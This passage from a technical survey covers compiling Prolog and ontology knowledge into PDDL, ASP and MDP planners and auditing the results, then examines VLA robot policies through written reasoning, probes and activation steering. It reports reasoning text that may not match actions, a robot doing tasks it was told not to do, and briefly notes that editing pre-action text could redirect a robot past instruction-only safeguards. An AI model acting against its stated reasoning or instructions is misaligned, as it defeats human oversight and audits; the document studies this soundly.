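The best measurements of compiling background knowledge into PDDL come from work on ontologies. An ontology formally describes concepts and how they relate. For example, it can state that any block with another block on it is blocked. Unlike Prolog and PDDL, ontologies treat a missing fact as unknown rather than false. In the systems Borgwardt describes, the actions look like PDDL actions, but a condition can depend on whether something follows from the current state and the ontology together.

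The compilation rewrites each such question as a set of Datalog rules. Datalog is a simple form of logic programming without lists or other compound terms. To find out whether *x* is a block, for example, the rules include:

```
Block(x) ← on(x, y)
Block(x) ← onblock(y, x)
on(x, y) ← onblock(x, y)
on(x, y) ← ontable(x, y)
```

Each rule becomes a derived predicate in PDDL. Borgwardt, Hoffmann and colleagues proved in 2022 that this works for every ontology whose queries can be rewritten into stratified Datalog, and that it preserves plan length, since the reasoning happens inside the derived predicates and adds no steps to the plan. The same argument applies to the part of a Prolog knowledge base that has stratified rules and no compound terms.

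Borgwardt, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Expressivity of Planning with Horn Description Logic Ontologies*, also found a limit on which ontology languages can be translated compactly. For Horn-ALCHOIQ, a fairly rich language, the PDDL file grows only polynomially. Horn-SROIQ extends this language with rules that chain relations together, such as "if x is attached to y and y is part of z, then x is attached to z". No translation from Horn-SROIQ can keep both the file and the plans to polynomial size, unless some complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are equal. This is because answering a question in Horn-SROIQ can take doubly exponential time, and PDDL's derived predicates cannot express such long computations in a small file.

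Borgwardt reports results for three successive compilations, all with Fast Downward as the planner. The first, by Calvanese and colleagues in 2016, replaced each question with one long formula. Planners tend to expand such formulas into a list of alternatives, which can become enormous. The 2021 version gave parts of the formulas names of their own by using derived predicates, and the 2022 version used the Datalog rules. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

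| Domain | Tasks | 2016 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 20 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Elevator | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Robot | 20 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| TaskAssign | 20 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| TPSA | 15 | 14 | 5 | 15 |
| VTA | 15 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| VTA-Roles | 15 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 125 | 85 | 95 | 125 |

The 2021 version did better in three domains and worse in three others. In its original test it had solved all 20 Robot tasks, which would bring its total to 103, and Borgwardt doesn't explain the difference in the slides. The 2022 version solved every task and took an average of 3.6 seconds to plan, compared with 20 for the 2016 version and 77 for the 2021 version. It also solved 91 of 110 new tasks with richer ontologies, including all 56 in a robot domain but only 15 of 30 in the Queens domain.

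All three columns describe the same problems and use the same planner, so the differences come from how the translator writes the PDDL. An engineer who compiles a Prolog knowledge base should expect planning performance to be just as sensitive to the translation. However, the 125 tasks come from earlier research on ontologies and web services, and don't show how well a planner would perform with a working robot's knowledge base.

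### Letting the ontology update the state

In these systems the ontology affects the conditions of actions but not their effects. Suppose b1 is on b2, the ontology allows a block to be on only one other block, and the robot moves b1 to b3. Adding "b1 is on block b3" produces a contradiction, because b1 is still on b2. Deleting the general fact "b1 is on b2" doesn't remove the contradiction if the state contains only the more specific fact "b1 is on block b2", from which the general one follows. Deleting the specific fact can erase the only evidence that b2 is a block.

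*Automated Planning with Ontologies under Coherence Update Semantics* (Borgwardt, Nhu and Röger, 2025) has the planner make these corrections automatically. An action only requests changes. Derived predicates then determine what else must change to keep the state consistent, and a second action carries out the whole update before the planner can start another. These update actions make every plan exactly twice as long but add no real choices to the search.

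They tested the method on 159 tasks with 30 minutes for each. The results depended heavily on small details of the translation:

| Translation | FF heuristic | Simplified FF | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 58 | 149 | 115 |
| With complex conditions split up | 154 | 146 | 113 |
| Older method, ontology ignored in effects | 84 | 159 | not reported |

With the basic translation, the ordinary FF heuristic did much worse than unguided search. It has to estimate how hard it is to make derived predicates false, and on these files that calculation often ran out of time or memory. The simplified version assumes that making them false takes no actions. Splitting complex conditions into small named parts fixed most of the problem for ordinary FF. The best result, 154, was slightly below the older method's 159, so the automatic corrections reduce performance slightly. The translation took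 less than 1.2 seconds even for the largest ontology.

A robot that needs the shortest plan has fewer options because Fast Downward's informative admissible heuristics, which guarantee a shortest plan, don't support derived predicates. Borgwardt and colleagues could still find shortest plans with unguided search, which solved 115 tasks.

### Compiling advice about the search

A logic program may also contain advice on how to plan. In Golog, a logic programming language, a programmer writes the outline of a plan and leaves some choices open. An outline might tell the robot to do two actions in order, then any one of three others, and then check that some condition holds. For PLANTOR's 20-block problem, an outline could restrict the robot to moving blocks that appear in the goal, ruling out the other 17.

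*Exploiting Procedural Domain Control Knowledge in State-of-the-Art Planners* (Baier, Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) shows how to compile such outlines into PDDL 2.1, so that any planner for that version can use them. In simplified terms, the translation adds fluents that record how far the plan has got through the outline, and it gives each action a precondition that the outline allows the action at that point. The PDDL file grows only polynomially, and planners became significantly faster. The translation did not cover procedures or parallel activities, but later work added both.

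A Golog program can also call a PDDL planner while it is running. When the interpreter reaches a part that requires planning, it translates that part into PDDL and continues with the plan the planner returns. Golog still handles what classical planning doesn't cover, such as gathering missing information. *On the Relative Expressiveness of ADL and Golog* (2008) notes that an early version worked only if the domain had already been described in ADL, the richer style of action description that PDDL adopted. A complete system would also have to translate Golog's own action descriptions.

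ASP users can add the same kind of advice directly in ASP. In *Domain-Dependent Knowledge in Answer Set Planning*, Son, Baral and colleagues express outlines as a few extra rules and prove that the answer sets then correspond to the plans that follow the outline. In their experiments, these rules reduced planning time for long plans, though they note that the rules don't guarantee a faster search.

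### From PDDL to answer set programming

The plasp system of Dimopoulos and colleagues goes in the opposite direction and translates PDDL into ASP. Each action becomes a handful of facts, such as `prec(a3,x2,1)`, which states that action a3 requires the variable x2 to have the value 1. The planning rules are the same for every domain. This one enforces all preconditions:

```
:- occurs(A,t), prec(A,X,V), not holds(X,V,t-1).
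```

It does for every action what Jiang and colleagues' constraint did for picking up a block.

Plasp can also put several actions into one step, which matters because an ASP solver has to consider every step separately. Dimopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that takes four actions. The number of steps depends on how strict plasp is about actions sharing one:

- If only one action may occur at a time, the plan has four steps.
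- If actions may share a step only when every order of them would work, it has three.
- If one workable order is enough, and all the preconditions already hold when the step begins, it has two.
- If actions may also rely on the results of others in the same step, it has one.

To give a robot an ordinary plan, the system puts the actions within each step into an order that works.

ASP could therefore be another target for PLANTOR's knowledge base. It accepts recursion through negation, so the two waiting rules would carry over, with one answer set for each choice of arm. The translation would still lose the cut and the order of the rules.

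## What compilation does to the audit

Saccon and colleagues expect that a PDDL planner such as OPTIC or Fast Downward would make PLANTOR faster, but that compiling the Prolog knowledge base into PDDL would make it less explainable and less modular. In Prolog, engineers can run consistency checks and connect statements about whole moves with statements about the arm. As a compromise, they suggest keeping the logic program, generating PDDL problems from it and letting a standard planner find the sequence of actions.

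They have not tested either version. How much the audit loses depends mostly on whether engineers keep the Prolog file after compilation. If they discard it and maintain the PDDL instead, an auditor loses everything that only Prolog offers. If they keep it and generate new PDDL for each problem, the auditor can still query the Prolog, but also needs evidence that the planner solved the problem the Prolog describes.

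The compromise would suit PLANTOR quite well. Fast Downward doesn't accept actions with durations, as its author Helmert notes, but PLANTOR's own search already splits each move into start and end actions that take no time. Fast Downward could plan with those actions, and the integer program could still work out the timing. The mappings to arm movements could stay in Prolog.

### What the compiled file hides

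In the Prolog action for moving a block across the table, one short entry requires the target to be empty:

```
[at(_,X2,Y2)]
```

The direct translation into PDDL is still easy to read:

```
(not (exists (?other - block) (at ?other ?to)))
```

Some planners accept neither "exists" nor "not" in a condition, so a compiler has to remove both. Micheli, Bit-Monnot and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Planning*, describe a Python library that does this and gives users a common interface to more than 40 planners. It replaces "exists" by writing out the condition for every object, and it replaces "not" by inventing a fluent that means the opposite. For two blocks, the result would look roughly like this:

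```
(not-at b1 ?to) (not-at b2 ?to)
```

The action's effects must now keep the new fluent up to date:

```
:effect (and (not (at ?b ?from))  (not-at ?b ?from)
             (at ?b ?to)          (not (not-at ?b ?to)))
```

With 20 blocks, the condition has 20 parts. If there are 24 positions and each block is at one of them, the initial state also needs 460 `not-at` facts. Someone who reads only this file must check that the list includes every block and that every action updates both `at` and `not-at` correctly. The condition covers only the blocks that were in the problem when it was compiled, so if an engineer adds b3 without compiling again, the arm may move b1 to b3's position.

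Other compilers split actions. Unified Planning's *Compilers Example* has two heaters, and switching one on while another is running causes an electrical failure. The original model has one action for switching on a heater, with the failure as a conditional effect. The compiler first splits this action into a version for when no heater is on and a version for when some heater is. It then splits the second version again, because "some heater" means heater 1 or heater 2. The plan's first step becomes `switch_heater_on_0(heater_1)`, and a reader can't tell from the name whether version 0 causes the failure.

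Compiling safety rules into the file can make it much larger. TCORE, a leading compiler for rules about the whole course of a plan, works only on instantiated actions. According to *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025), the instantiated problem can be orders of magnitude larger than the original. PLANTOR's 20-block problem has 33,120 versions of the table-to-table move alone, more than anyone would read through.

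An auditor may also want to see how the system reached a conclusion. Suppose b4 is on b3, b3 on b2 and b2 on b1. Prolog can show that b4 is above b1 because b4 is on b3 and b3 is above b1, and then show why b3 is above b1 in the same way. A PDDL planner derives the same conclusion but typically doesn't report the steps. If the original rules still exist, the auditor can recover the steps by copying the state back into Prolog.

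Queries about the actions are easier to replace. The earlier Prolog query looked for any action that moves a block without requiring the block to be clear. PDDL has no query language, but Unified Planning represents actions as Python objects, so an engineer could write the same check as a short program. The standard validator VAL and Krarup and colleagues' method for comparing a plan with alternatives both work on PDDL files, so the auditor gains these tools as well.

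### Tracing a plan back to its source

The plan itself changes much less than the conditions do. Here is the second step of the two-block plan in PDDL, followed by the same step in Prolog:

```
(move-table-to-block a1 b2 b1 p31 p22)
move_table_to_block(a1, b2, 3, 1, 2, 2)
```

A program gets from the first to the second by dropping b1, which Prolog can find again from the position, and turning position names back into coordinates. A compiler can record such changes as it makes them. In Unified Planning, each compiler also returns a function that converts a compiled action into the action it came from. The heater example uses four compilers, so the program applies their four functions in reverse order. This restores the original names of the six steps, and a validator confirms that the steps solve the original problem.

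PLANTOR could run the same check in Prolog, starting from the initial state and testing each step against the original action. This should be fast, because PLANTOR already does something similar when it adds the arm movements, which takes less than a millisecond. The check would have to stop at the first unmet condition, whereas PLANTOR's pseudo-code leaves out any action whose conditions are unmet.

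This check catches any translation error that leads to an illegal plan or a missed goal. If the compiler mistranslates the underscore in `at(_,X2,Y2)` and the planner moves b1 onto b2's position, Prolog rejects the move. The check also catches more drastic failures. *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (2014) describes a case in which the compiled problem has no possible initial state. The empty plan then counts as a solution, although it achieves nothing in the original problem.

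A mistake in converting the plan back to Prolog can do little harm if the robot executes the converted plan, since that is the plan Prolog has checked. But an error in the Prolog rules themselves will go unnoticed, because the compiler copies it into the PDDL and the check uses the same faulty rule. The check also doesn't show whether the plan is longer than necessary. If the translation wrongly forbids a useful action, the planner may still find a longer plan that passes.

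Some compilers come with a proof, which reduces the need to check each plan. *A Planning Compilation to Reason about Goal Achievement at Planning Time* (2025) proves that every plan for its compiled problem gives a plan for the original. Each compiled action corresponds to an original one, and the compiler only adds preconditions to it, so any action that is legal in the compiled problem is also legal in the original. The proof covers only the method, so an implementation could still contain errors.

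### When the planner reports no plan

A compiler can also make a solvable problem look impossible. Suppose that, in the two-block example, it omits the fact `(not-at b2 p22)` from the initial state. The arm can then never move a block across the table to (2,2), because the condition that the target is empty never holds. It can't stack a block there either, since there is no block at (2,2) to put it on. The planner correctly reports that the compiled problem has no plan, although the original has a plan of two moves.

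There is no returned plan to check here. A certificate of unsolvability would prove only that the compiled file has no plan, and that result applies to the Prolog program only if the translation is right.

Nebel (2000), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, requires that a compiled problem have a plan if and only if the original does. A proof that every compiled plan works in the original problem covers only one direction. The other direction requires a proof that compilation never removes every solution to a solvable problem.

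Without such a proof, engineers can test the compiler on small problems that Prolog can solve. They translate Prolog's plan into the compiled language and run a validator on it. In the example, the validator would stop at the first move and report `(not-at b2 p22)` as an unmet condition, which identifies the missing fact. But a few successful tests don't show that the compiler is correct for every problem, so a report of "no plan" remains less trustworthy than a plan that has passed the check.

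### A readable draft before the PDDL

*TIC* (Translate-Infer-Compile; Agarwal and Sreepathy, 2024) puts a logic program between the user and the PDDL. A language model translates the user's description into a short ASP program, an ASP solver works out what follows from it, and ordinary code converts the result into a PDDL problem. The PDDL actions already exist and don't change.

One of their tasks describes a bar with five shot glasses, all clean, but mentions only four of them by name. The language model writes two lines about the glasses:

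```
cardinality(shot, 5).
init(clean(X)) :- object(X, shot).
```

The solver creates the fifth glass and derives that each one is clean, so the PDDL file contains five facts, from `(clean shot1)` to `(clean shot5)`. A language model that writes these facts directly sometimes omits the fifth glass. The ASP version is also easier to compare with the user's description, because it keeps "all shot glasses are clean" as a single statement.

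Agarwal and Sreepathy tested this on seven standard domains with 20 tasks each. They compared it with LLM+P, a method in which the language model writes the PDDL problem directly after seeing an example. An answer counted as correct only if it was equivalent to the reference file, which is a stricter test than whether a planner can solve it. When TIC also had an example from the same domain, GPT-4 got every task right in all three runs. With LLM+P, GPT-4 averaged 64%, ranging from 0% on Floortile to 100% on Barman, the domain with the shot glasses. In Floortile, robots paint a grid of tiles, and the description gives only the robots' positions. TIC has a rule that every tile without a robot is clear:

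```
init(clear(T)) :- object(T, tile), not init(robot_at(_, T)).
```

They also had GPT-3.5 reword the descriptions. TIC with GPT-4 again got everything right, while LLM+P scored 100% in two domains and 0% in the other five. On Grippers, LLM+P fell from 95% to 0%, which seems a large drop for a change of wording. One discrepancy is enough to fail a task, so LLM+P may have made the same small mistake every time.

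TIC performed worse without an example from the domain. The better of two general prompts still gave GPT-4 at least 95% in every domain with the original wording, but GPT-3.5 scored 0% in two of those domains.

These models are old, and newer ones need less help. The models that Balyo and colleagues tested translated more than nine in ten goals correctly without an ASP step, although that test didn't include initial states. TIC's advantage in accuracy is therefore probably smaller today. The ASP version would still be easier to audit, as long as the auditor also checks the solver's rules. People write some of these rules by hand, and a wrong one could add the same false fact to every task in its domain.

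### Diagrams for a retirement-home robot

Readers of a DeVPlan model don't need to know any logic notation. Gragera, Díaz-de-Mera and colleagues (2025) present DeVPlan in *Towards a No Code Deployment of Social Robotics Use Cases* as a tool for designing a robot's behaviour by drawing diagrams. Each box lists facts that must hold, and each arrow is an action that leads from one box to another. A compiler turns the boxes into preconditions and the changes on the arrows into effects, and a PDDL planner combines the actions into a plan.

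The diagram doesn't show everything in the PDDL. In a game with blocks, the designer draws the normal course of the game on one page and what to do if the child leaves on another. The compiler then adds `(not (missing-child ?c))` to every action on the first page. For each box the designer marks as a checkpoint, the compiler also creates an extra action that sends the game back to that point by deleting the facts that have become true since.

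These extra actions don't change sensed facts, because the robot can't undo something in the world by deleting a fact from a file. But the designer has to label the sensed facts correctly. If "b1 is on b2" has the wrong label, going back to a checkpoint could delete that fact while b1 is still on b2.

A reader could also mistake the arrows for a fixed order. The planner only has to respect the preconditions and effects, so it can leave one sequence halfway through, do something from another and come back later. The reader needs the plan to find out what the robot will do.

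Gragera and colleagues used DeVPlan for two tasks in a retirement home in Málaga, Spain, where a wheeled robot called CLARC announced the menu and set up video calls. In the four-step menu plan, the robot drives from its charging base to the hall, plays a sound, reads out the menu and drives back.

Anyone can follow this, but it omits that the robot also announces it is going to charge when its destination is the charging base. The instruction to make that announcement is in a separate file that translates planned actions into robot commands, so the robot behaves differently on the two drives even though the plan uses the same action, MOVE, for both.

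Designing, building and testing both tasks took less than a week. The robot interacted with five people who had no experience of activities with robots, and with residents in the corridors and halls. Some early runs failed and someone had to restart the system by hand, but by the third day every interaction worked. Gragera and colleagues don't report how many runs there were or what caused the failures.

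They also asked 54 computer engineering students, working in pairs, to model one simple problem in PDDL and another in DeVPlan. On the first problem, the pairs who used DeVPlan reported less effort and more confidence. The study relied on questionnaires and didn't test whether the students could find a mistake in someone else's diagram, as an auditor would have to.

### From Prolog to a table of actions

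The Trento group's other system compiles Prolog into a Markov decision process instead of PDDL. Saccon and colleagues published it in IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters in January 2026. Starting from the initial state, a Prolog program tries every action in every reachable state and writes the possible results and their probabilities to a file for Storm, a program that analyses probabilistic models. Storm calculates the best action for each state, and the robot receives these actions as a table.

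In one task, a person builds three pillars from blocks that a robot arm offers on a tray. The model's state is mainly the height of each pillar, and an action such as `tti` means "offer two top blocks and one intermediate block". Three pillars with four possible heights each give 4³ = 64 states, and five pillars give 4⁵ = 1,024. The largest model in the tests had 2,027 states. A person can look up any row in a table of that size but would struggle to see a pattern across all the rows.

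A program can still search the whole table, which helps show what the robot will never do. The table covers every state in the model, whereas a symbolic plan covers only one run. In another task, an automated vehicle crosses a factory and can wait, proceed or, in one version, speed up. If no row contains "speed up", the vehicle won't speed up as long as it follows the table.

The table doesn't explain the choices, which depend on the probabilities, the rewards and the question that the user puts to Storm. Saccon and colleagues generated two tables for the factory vehicle from the same knowledge base by asking Storm different questions. The first table maximised the chance of crossing without an emergency stop and succeeded in every run in three of the five simulated tests. The second minimised crossing time, regardless of emergency stops, and succeeded in less than 4% of runs in each of the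 five. Both tables have the same format, so an auditor needs to know which question produced which table.

The compiler also splits an action's probability equally among the ways the person could carry it out, an assumption that doesn't appear in the knowledge base. Suppose the person takes a base block from the tray with probability 0.75 and could put it on either of two empty pillars. The compiler gives each pillar a probability of 0.375, though the person may nearly always start with the nearer one. An expert has to supply the 0.75, because the language model that drafts the knowledge base can't estimate it.

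The translation can also hide some mistakes in the knowledge base. If an effect would delete a fluent that isn't true in the current state, the compiler treats that outcome as changing nothing. A misspelt fluent could therefore turn a real outcome into one that has no effect, and Storm would calculate the best actions for the wrong model without reporting an error.

Saccon and colleagues also tried the pillar task with a real robot arm. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, each did the task twice and completed the structure every time. A person checks the knowledge base before the compiler runs, but nobody has tested whether that person would notice a wrong action in the finished table.

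## What can be read from an end-to-end policy

An end-to-end policy has no symbolic plan to inspect, so an auditor needs other evidence of what the robot will do, why it will do it, and what it will never do. Researchers have looked for this evidence in text the model writes before acting and in the network's internal activity.

### One decision of a VLA

Much of the recent research on VLA internals uses π0.5, an older relative of π0.7 with about 3 billion parameters. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe how it works. In the two-block task, one decision would go roughly like this:

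1. The vision-language backbone, a network called PaliGemma, converts the pictures and the instruction into tokens, which are lists of numbers, and processes them together.
2. A second network, the action expert, has 50 positions, one for each action in the next chunk. They start out as random noise.
3. The action expert draws on the backbone's tokens at each of its 18 layers and gradually turns the noise into 50 motor commands. This technique is called flow matching.
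4. The arm carries out the commands, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

The chunk is the closest thing to a plan in this cycle, and a program can examine it before the arm moves. It might show the gripper heading towards b1. But it consists of small movements that don't name any block, and it probably ends before the arm gets near b2. The network may carry information about later steps in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute, but it contains no list of steps that a program could look up. Because the starting point is random, the same pictures and instruction can also produce slightly different movements on another run.

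An end-to-end policy has no named actions for a plan validator to check. An auditor also can't rule out a behaviour by finding that it is missing from a list of possible actions, because the network can output any combination of movements.

### Text written before acting

Some VLAs write a short text before each chunk of actions. Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot packing a bag. The robot's text names the next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and then describes the motion, such as "left arm moves forward". When a water bottle slipped out of the right hand and landed near the left, the next text was about picking it up with the left hand.

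Google DeepMind writes that people can use the text its vision-language-action model (VLA) produces to predict the robot's next steps, but describes its evidence as qualitative. Hansen and Xu write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the current planning model can hand the movements over to any VLA. However, the VLA may fail to carry out its instruction. In tests of the 1.5 system, the overall failure rate was 22%, and 9 of those percentage points came from the VLA failing to complete a step. Parada does not mention whether the new VLA still writes its own text.

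Reading the text helps an auditor only if the robot's actions depend on it. A model could write "pick up b1 first because b2 goes on top" and then reach for b1 for some other reason, such as having seen many similar tables in training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy decides, from functional reasoning, which improves performance but may not be faithful.

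One way to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its actions is to cut the reasoning short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) does this with a VLA trained in embodied chain-of-thought, the technique that introduced written reasoning to these models. The researchers make the model act after only some of its reasoning steps and measure how far the action differs from the one it chooses after the full text. A large difference means that the missing text mattered. The difference was notably small when the model wrote no reasoning at all, so it could choose much the same action without the text. The researchers think this is probably because they started from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning.

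Another test is to change the text. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new text before every chunk of ten actions. They used ten simulated tasks that all take place in the same kitchen scene, so the picture alone doesn't reveal what the robot should do. They then replaced the objects in the instruction, the text or both. "Turn on the stove", for example, became "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of this table covers 600 attempts, and success always means completing the original task:

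| Instruction | Text before acting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot received the same wrong instruction, and the correct text raised success by 48 percentage points. All ten tasks improved, by 10 to 87 points. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the remaining gap was 38 points.

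In the second row, the text named the wrong object throughout, yet the robot still did the right task in about three quarters of the attempts. An auditor relying on the text would have expected it to do something else. However, most of the substitute objects weren't in the scene, so the model may have followed the instruction instead because it couldn't do what the text described. Text that named another visible object might have caused the robot to do the wrong task more often.

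How much the text matters also depends on the task and the model. In earlier runs on four sets of tasks, putting the wrong object in the text lowered success by 19 points in the kitchen scene but by only 3 to 6 points in the others, where the picture shows more of the goal. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of the GraspVLA model in which the text and the instruction described different tasks. The model did the task in the text 94% of the time and never did the one in the instruction.

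If the text does control the robot, people can edit it to correct mistakes. Trinh and colleagues report that embodied chain-of-thought's developers raised success on their hardest tasks from 32% to 80% by rewriting the text once per attempt in response to human feedback. But an attacker who can edit the text can also redirect the robot, and safeguards that check only the user's instruction won't detect this.

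The text can therefore help predict the next movement, but it is at best a partial explanation. It also does not show what the robot will never do. DeepThinkVLA replaces its text every ten actions. A real arm would typically complete ten actions within a second or two, so a person could hardly approve each new text.

Developers are trying to make the text more reliable. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* trains a policy with a critic that rewards text for matching the scene and for following logically from one step to the next. This made the policy 1.6 times as responsive to rare changes in a scene as a leading alternative. But text can meet both standards without causing the action, so a high critic score doesn't prove the text is faithful. *Do What You Say* (2025) focuses on the mismatch between the written plan and the physical result of the actions, which is easier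 to check because it doesn't require knowing how the network made its decision.

Training on written reasoning may improve a robot's performance even if the robot produces no readable text when it acts. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that reasoning helps mainly by shaping what the network learns, and its training method includes "reasoning dropout", which leaves out some of the reasoning.

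### Reading facts from hidden layers

A VLA that writes nothing still has to process what it sees. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, tried to recover fluents such as "the bowl is on the plate" from the activations of OpenVLA. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train separately while leaving the VLA unchanged. A probe takes the activations **h** of one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, and computes

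**ŷ** = σ(**Wh** + **b**).

Training sets the weights **W** and **b**, and the function σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. Each entry of **ŷ** is the probe's estimate for one fluent. If the entry for on(bowl_1, plate_1) is close to 1, the probe predicts that the bowl is on the plate.

Lu and colleagues trained two probes for each of 33 layers. One probe in each pair predicted facts about objects, and the other predicted facts about the action, such as whether the robot had grasped the bowl and which object it should move towards next. The correct answers came from the simulator. Accuracy was above 90% for most layers and clearly lower for the first layer.

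They put all the frames from each attempt in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe couldn't score well by recognising a nearly identical frame. They also removed facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, because a probe can get these right by always giving the same answer.

That second filter is quite loose. If a fact is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "false" is 95% accurate. Lu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of such constant guesses or of probes trained on shuffled labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the 90% reflects information in the network. They also acknowledge that their ten tasks made probing easy, because the robot always put one of two bowls on the same plate and nothing else on the table changed place between tasks.

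All 50 attempts in the data were also successful, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe works when the robot is about to make a mistake, which is when an auditor would most want to use one.

Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in the network, which may not use it. Grant and colleagues trained probes on five VLAs to identify what kind of instruction the robot had received, and the probes were right more than 99% of the time. Yet the robots often ignored the instruction. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. A version of OpenVLA succeeded in 96% of attempts on one set of tasks with no instruction, because the scene made the goal obvious. In scenes with several possible goals, its success rate without an instruction fell to 12%.

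A probe that monitors whether the robot is about to move towards the plate could give a short warning, but Lu and colleagues' probes mostly describe the present. The researchers send the probes' outputs to DIARC, a symbolic robot system that could detect contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in the drawer. After a failure, a log of these outputs might show that the network had mistaken one bowl for another, but not that this mistake caused the failure.

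Someone also has to decide in advance which facts to look for and train a probe for each. This takes some of the same work as writing a knowledge base, and the resulting probes still describe only a state, not a plan.

### Changing what the network computes

To find out whether a VLA uses some piece of information, researchers can alter it and see whether the robot behaves differently. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

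FFN(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) **w**ᵢ.

The input *x* determines the weights *f*ᵢ(*x*), but the vectors **w**ᵢ are the same for every input. A vector can make some output words more likely than others, and those words give a clue to its meaning. If the top words for a vector are "slow", "slowly" and "gradual", for instance, Häon and colleagues would count it as a "slow" vector. To steer the robot, they chose a group of such vectors and set their weights to a fixed value, whatever the cameras showed.

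In simulation, "fast" vectors in OpenVLA made the gripper move 28% further on average than "slow" ones. On a real arm that carried soft toys, controlled by a version of π0, the "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest movements, but "high" and "fast" vectors made little difference. Random vectors also had little effect, so the results for "low" and "slow" probably depend on the vectors' meaning.

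In the speed test on the real arm, Häon and colleagues computed the movements that each version would make but had the robot perform only the unsteered ones, so that they could compare all the versions on the same pictures. The "slow" vectors changed the computed commands, but the test did not measure whether the arm would complete the task more slowly.

Häon and colleagues also found that a vector's meaning can shift between models, between tasks and over time. Their method can't always distinguish "slow and careful" from "slow and stuck". An engineer could test such a vector's effect and then use it to adjust a robot, but an auditor couldn't rely on its label in a new situation.

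Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of a vision-language-action model (VLA) during one task and put them into the same VLA during another, overwriting what it would have computed. π0.5 then followed the path from the first task 99.6% of the time, compared with 57% for GR00T N1.5 and 52% for SmolVLA.

They repeated this with π0.5 on a real arm, which could either put a soft toy in a bowl or stack blocks. With activations recorded during block stacking, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 attempts in which the instruction was about the toy. The reverse swap worked in 18 of 26 attempts. In another test, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after recording the activations, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts, even when nothing was there.

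Grant and colleagues conclude that the VLA stores tasks as movements to fixed coordinates, which seems too strong as a description of its normal behaviour. They replaced the activations in the last two layers of the action expert with recorded ones. The network has nearly finished computing its movements by those layers, so it is not surprising that the arm repeated the earlier movements. Without the recorded activations, the same robot went to the object's new position.

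Their finding about where the goal is represented is more useful for an auditor. In four of five VLAs, changing the vision-language backbone's activations at the positions of the instruction made the robot pursue a chosen goal without any instruction. Random changes and changes taken from the wrong task did not. This is good evidence that those activations help determine the goal, so they can partly explain an action afterwards. Predicting the goal from them in advance is harder. In π0.5, a classifier using the backbone's activations identified the goal correctly 76% of the time at best.

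Other groups had similar results in 2026. According to Grant and colleagues, Swann and colleagues influenced which object π0.5 chose on a real robot that had received no instruction, and Buurmeijer and colleagues changed both its grasp and its choice of object. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines how π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a more recent model, respond internally to different changes in the wording of an instruction.

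None of this comes close to fully describing a VLA. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into features people may be able to name, and found 79 concepts related to handling objects. Switching off a single feature often changed nothing, apparently because several features represent the same concept. An auditor who disables a feature for "grasp the knife" therefore can't conclude that the robot will never grasp a knife.

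An autoencoder's description of a policy can also look accurate and still omit information the policy needs. When the researchers averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 actions in a chunk, the autoencoder captured over 95% of the variation. But when they put its reconstruction back into the network, the success rate fell from 90% to 3%. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

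### Relying on tests instead

A developer can argue that none of this is necessary. If a robot has done a job thousands of times without harming anyone, that is a good reason to trust it, even if no one can read its activations. Tests also cover the whole robot, including its cameras and gripper, whereas a symbolic plan can be correct and still fail because a block is a few centimetres out of place.

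Google DeepMind's benchmark for its VLA Gemini Robotics 1.5 had 230 tasks. Over 90% of the test runs during development took place in simulation, which makes it practical to try many objects and scenes. Parada describes a new safety benchmark for Gemini Robotics 2, ASIMOV-Agentic, which includes situations where the planning model should refuse an unsafe action or ask a person for help.

Strong claims about a robot's reliability require many test runs. If a robot completes *n* independent runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, or 1% after 300 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs, which is plausible in simulation but slow on a real arm. Simulated runs are weaker evidence, however. Google DeepMind reports that its simulator ranks models in much the same order as real tests do. This helps a developer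 choose the better model but doesn't establish how often that model will fail in a real kitchen.

The calculation also assumes that future situations resemble the tests, and VLAs can be sensitive to small differences. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that reliably put a can of soup into a basket but dropped it on the floor when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left. Many of these policies succeed in over 90% of standard tests. In a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, which Grant and colleagues also cite, slightly moving the objects cut the success rates of OpenVLA and the original π0 to zero, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time.

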